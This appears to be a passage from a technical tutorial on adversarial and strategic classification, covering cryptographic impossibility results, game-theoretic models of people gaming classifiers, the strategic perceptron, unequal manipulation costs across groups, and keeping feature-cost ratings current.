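Training against a set of ratings works in the example because one classifier does fairly well under both tables. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem where no classifier of moderate size can do this. Some entries of each input are protected, and the adversary can change all the others freely. A small classifier can be robust if the designer knows which entries are protected, but if the adversary chooses them after studying the finished classifier, she can fool it with high probability.

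In the simplest version, an input has three entries, two of them protected. Each entry is a copy of the correct class, encrypted with its own secret key. A classifier can use an entry only if it has stored that entry's key.

- If the designer knows which entries are protected, she stores the key to one of them, and the classifier is always right.
- If she doesn't know but has room for all three keys, the classifier can decrypt every entry and take a majority vote. The adversary can change only one entry, so the vote is still right.
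- If she has room for one key and the adversary moves last, the adversary leaves that entry unprotected and replaces it with an encryption of the wrong class. The other two entries are still correct, but the classifier can't decrypt them.

The full version has n entries and keys of ℓ bits each. The adversary finds out which keys the classifier holds by sending it test inputs. She flips the class in the first entry of many inputs and checks whether the classifier's accuracy changes noticeably. If it doesn't, she leaves that entry flipped and goes on to the next. If it does, she restores the entry and adds it to a list of entries the classifier depends on. She then chooses a protected set that excludes the listed entries and falsifies only those entries. This works against every efficient classifier smaller than nℓ/2 bits.

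The proof has to rule out a classifier that stores a short summary of the keys. Döttling and colleagues therefore use *big-key encryption*, in which any program that can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 noticeably better than chance must contain the whole key. The keys are random, so nobody can compress them. The adversary needs only short public keys to encrypt her own entries. Such a scheme exists if either of two standard problems, decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors, is as hard as cryptographers believe. With 10,000 entries and keys of 10 billion bits, a designer who knows of one protected entry needs about 10 billion bits of storage, while by the formula one who doesn't needs at least 50 trillion.

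Little of this applies directly to a loan or phishing classifier. Its features aren't encrypted, storing a weight for each of 30 features takes almost no space, and the adversary can't choose which features are easy to falsify. But the result rules out a general method that would make a compact classifier robust for every problem and every set of ratings.

The order of moves is more realistic than the encryption. An adversary who can test a classifier can find out which features it relies on, then concentrate on falsifying them. Tong and colleagues did something similar with the supposedly fixed features of PDF files. Uneven training makes this more rewarding because it moves weight onto the features the designer rated hard to falsify. This is a good reason to spread weight over several of them.

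### When everyone responds to the classifier

People other than fraudsters also adapt to classifiers. Researchers who study *strategic classification* assume that anyone, qualified or not, may alter their features to get a better decision if doing so is easy enough. In this work, a positive classification is the outcome people want, such as an accepted application, whereas in the earlier sections it meant a malicious input.

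*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. The designer publishes a classifier, and each person then makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, provided acceptance is worth more to them than the effort. The designer wants the final decisions to be correct for people's original features. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with more books do better. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books to get their children admitted, even if nobody reads them.

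When costs are linear, the designer can use them as the weights. Suppose raising a test score by one point costs 0.5 and adding an hour of volunteering costs 0.1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, every unit an applicant spends raises the total score by exactly one point, however the applicant divides the spending. If acceptance is worth 2, every applicant can gain up to 2 points, so the designer raises the threshold by 2. These weights are inversely proportional to the susceptibilities, as in the earlier example where the adversary had a single budget.

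Hardt and colleagues prove that a method of this kind can come as close as desired to the best possible accuracy, given enough unaltered labelled examples. Their bound requires about 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, though such bounds usually overstate the number needed. The designer also has to know the costs, and these have to be *separable*, which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and changing from one set to another costs the difference. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

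The linear formula counts only the net change, so it treats adding a test point as effortless for an applicant who gives up five hours of volunteering. If the designer's weights are even slightly out of proportion to how hard each feature really is to change, people can trade one feature for the other and raise their scores without limit.

Real costs are unlikely to work like this, and the experiment by Hardt and colleagues added a further cost for large changes. They used 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and deliberately gave their method the wrong costs. In one test, the assumed cost vector was about 23 degrees away from the true one. The method still did better than an ordinary support vector machine, even when spammers made only small changes. This suggests that rough ratings can help, although the researchers made up both the true costs and the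 errors.

#### Errors in both directions

Kireev and colleagues pointed out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs. Using a lower bound is safe when only malicious inputs change, but it can fail when qualified people also alter their features, because the designer sets the threshold expecting them to.

Suppose qualified applicants start with a score of 5.0, unqualified ones start with 4.9, and everyone can add 2 points. A threshold of 7 classifies them all correctly. If people can add only 1.9, the qualified applicants reach 6.9 and are all rejected. If they can add 2.1, the unqualified ones reach 7.0 and are all accepted.

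Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general result of this type. However slightly two sets of ratings differ in the relative difficulty of falsifying each feature, there is a population that can be classified perfectly under either set, but every classifier that is perfect under one set is wrong half the time under the other. They construct the population to exploit the particular error, so a similar error should do less harm on most real data. If the unqualified applicants in the example start at 4.0, a threshold of 6.5 works whenever people can add at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 points.

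### Learning the costs from feedback

If the designer can update the classifier as people arrive, she may be able to correct her estimates. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) adapts a classic training method, the perceptron. After wrongly rejecting someone, the perceptron adds that person's features to its weights, and after wrongly accepting someone, it subtracts that person's features.

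The ordinary perceptron can cycle through the same weights forever, even when other weights would classify everyone correctly. Suppose a qualified person is at (0, −1), an unqualified one is at (−0.5, −1), and each can move up to 0.5. With weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero, the unqualified person moves to (0, −1) and is accepted. The perceptron subtracts that point, and the weights become (1, 1). The qualified person is now too far from the boundary to reach it, so the perceptron adds the same point back and the weights return to (1, 0). Weights of (1, 0.5) would classify both people correctly.

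Ahmadi and colleagues fix this with two changes. They raise the threshold by the distance people can move. When an unqualified person lands exactly on the threshold, they assume the person moved the full distance and undo the move before updating the weights.

If the effort needed to change each feature is known, people change only the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort, as Lowd and Meek found for spammers. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that there is always a single best feature to change, and it can then work out which change to undo. With 30 features, original feature vectors of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 between the classes, and changes of at most 0.5, the limit on the number of mistakes is 100 for the ordinary perceptron when nobody changes anything, 225 when people can move the same distance in every direction, and 7,075 when some features take more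 effort to change than others. These limits assume that some linear classifier separates the original data perfectly. The last also assumes that a higher value on any feature counts in a person's favour.

The algorithm can also estimate how far people can move when that distance is unknown but equal in every direction. Anyone who could have reached the threshold would have done so, which leaves a gap just below it. The estimate was too high if somebody appears inside the expected gap, and too low if mistakes exceed the limit. But when features differ in how hard they are to change, and those differences are unknown, the algorithm can't identify which feature people changed. Ahmadi and colleagues solve that case only if people can alter a single feature, so the method doesn't yet help a designer who doubts the whole rating table.

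#### When each person's options are unknown

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) assumes that each person has a different, unknown ability to change their features. The designer has a list of candidate classifiers, one of which would make no mistakes, and learns the correct answer for each person after making a decision.

If she sees a person's original features before choosing a classifier, she can rank the candidates by how far this person would have to move to be accepted, and use the one in the middle. If a qualified person gets rejected, she can discard every candidate that requires at least as large a move, since it would have rejected them too. If an unqualified person gets accepted, she can discard every candidate that requires the same move or a smaller one. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so with 1,000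 candidates she makes at most nine mistakes.

If she sees the original features only after choosing, the limit can rise to 999. Choosing at random among the remaining candidates delays the mistakes but doesn't lower this limit.

To use the ranking, the person training the classifier must know the ratings, which determine how a move is measured, but not the budgets, which limit how far each person can go. Shao and colleagues also prove that if people's options can take any form, the number of mistakes can grow almost in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers, even with the best feedback. The proof uses a specially constructed case, so unknown ratings alone may be easier to handle.

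All these guarantees require feedback that many operators don't have. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and rarely sees what an applicant would have written if there had been nothing to gain.

Most recent work still assumes that the designer knows what people can change. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) assumes a known list of possible changes and calls this standard in its branch of the field. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) reduces how many labels the designer needs, but its algorithm also has access to the costs. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a very simple family of classifiers that becomes impossible to learn once people respond.

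### When the same change costs some people more

Giving each feature a single rating also assumes that everyone can change that feature equally easily. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups, one of which can change its features more easily, and uses test preparation for US college admissions as an example.

Suppose an entrance test runs from 0 to 1 and a student is qualified if their score without coaching is at least 0.5. Admission is worth 1 to every student. Raising a score by 0.1 costs a well-off student 0.25 and a poorer one 0.5, so well-off students can raise their scores by at most 0.4 and poorer students by at most 0.2. The college knows this but has to use the same cut-off for everyone. In the table, uncoached scores are evenly spread in both groups.

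| Cut-off | Well-off students admitted from | Poorer students admitted from | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% of well-off students, all unqualified and admitted |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10% of each group |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20% of poorer students, all qualified and rejected |

A college that plans for the average student expects coaching to add 0.3 and sets the cut-off at 0.8. It admits unqualified well-off students and rejects qualified poorer ones. If the groups are the same size, 10% of all decisions are wrong at every cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9, so the choice of cut-off only determines who suffers from the errors. Hu and colleagues prove that the optimal classifier in their model makes errors that favour the group that finds it easier to falsify features.

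Poorer students who get in also spend more on coaching. With a cut-off of 0.8, a student who would score 0.7 without coaching has to spend 0.5 if poorer and 0.25 if well-off. In work presented at the same conference, Smitha Milli and colleagues call the cost that qualified people have to bear the *social burden* and find that it rises with the institution's accuracy.

Subsidies can leave students worse off. Suppose the college considers it worse to reject a qualified student than to admit an unqualified one, so it uses a cut-off of 0.7. It then subsidises coaching until both groups face the lower cost. Everyone can now add 0.4 to their score, and the college can decide every case correctly by raising the cut-off to 0.9. A poorer student who would score 0.6 without coaching used to spend 0.5 to get in and now spends 0.75. Well-off students also have to spend more, or no longer get in. Only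 the college is better off. Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist in their model, but not that they are common.

This conflicts with the advice to base each rating on the easiest known method of falsification, which corresponds to the cut-off of 0.9. That cut-off suits security but rejects the most qualified students from the poorer group. An honest student who refuses coaching would have to reach 0.9 unaided. A designer who rates features for the most capable fraudster should therefore check how many honest people in each group the resulting classifier rejects.

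### When ratings go out of date

Accurate ratings can become wrong as prices change, and the classifier itself may change the prices. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) cites reports on US colleges that stopped requiring standardised tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

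A college that brought the test back with its old rating would therefore underestimate how cheaply applicants can raise their scores. Because this evidence is about mostly legitimate coaching, it shows that prices respond to what a classifier rewards, but it doesn't show how quickly forgery tools get cheaper.

Alhanouti and colleagues model two rounds of decisions, in which the classifier's weights in the first round affect how hard features are to game in the second. The designer knows this difficulty exactly for the first round but only within a range for the second. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, a classifier that accounted for the weights' later effect did somewhat worse in the first round but had a lower total loss. Part of the gain came from choosing weights that made later gaming harder. The result depends on an assumed rule for how weights affect later difficulty,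 which a real college would have to estimate.

A new tool for falsifying a feature has the same effect as a fall in price. If feature 2 in the three-classifier example is the age of a domain, and old domains halve in price every year, the feature's susceptibility doubles every year. C would stop catching the example input after about 2.3 years, when s_2 passes 1.0. The designer can plan for this by including in U the lowest prices she expects before the next review. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that their error bound still holds when costs change, as long as the costs stay within the set.

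For each feature, she can calculate in advance the price at which the classifier would start to fail, and review the rating well before the market reaches it. She should also re-rate:

- when anyone finds a new way to falsify a feature, even if no attacker has used it yet;
- after retraining has moved a lot of weight onto a feature, since finding a cheap way to falsify it is now worth more;
- when many inputs land just on the accepted side of the threshold and few fall just short of it, because this suggests that people are adjusting their features to pass.

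A shortage of scores just below the threshold can also show how many points applicants are adding by falsifying features. If the ratings imply that applicants can add up to 2 points, but almost nobody scores within 4 points below the threshold, at least one feature has probably become easier to falsify than its rating suggests.
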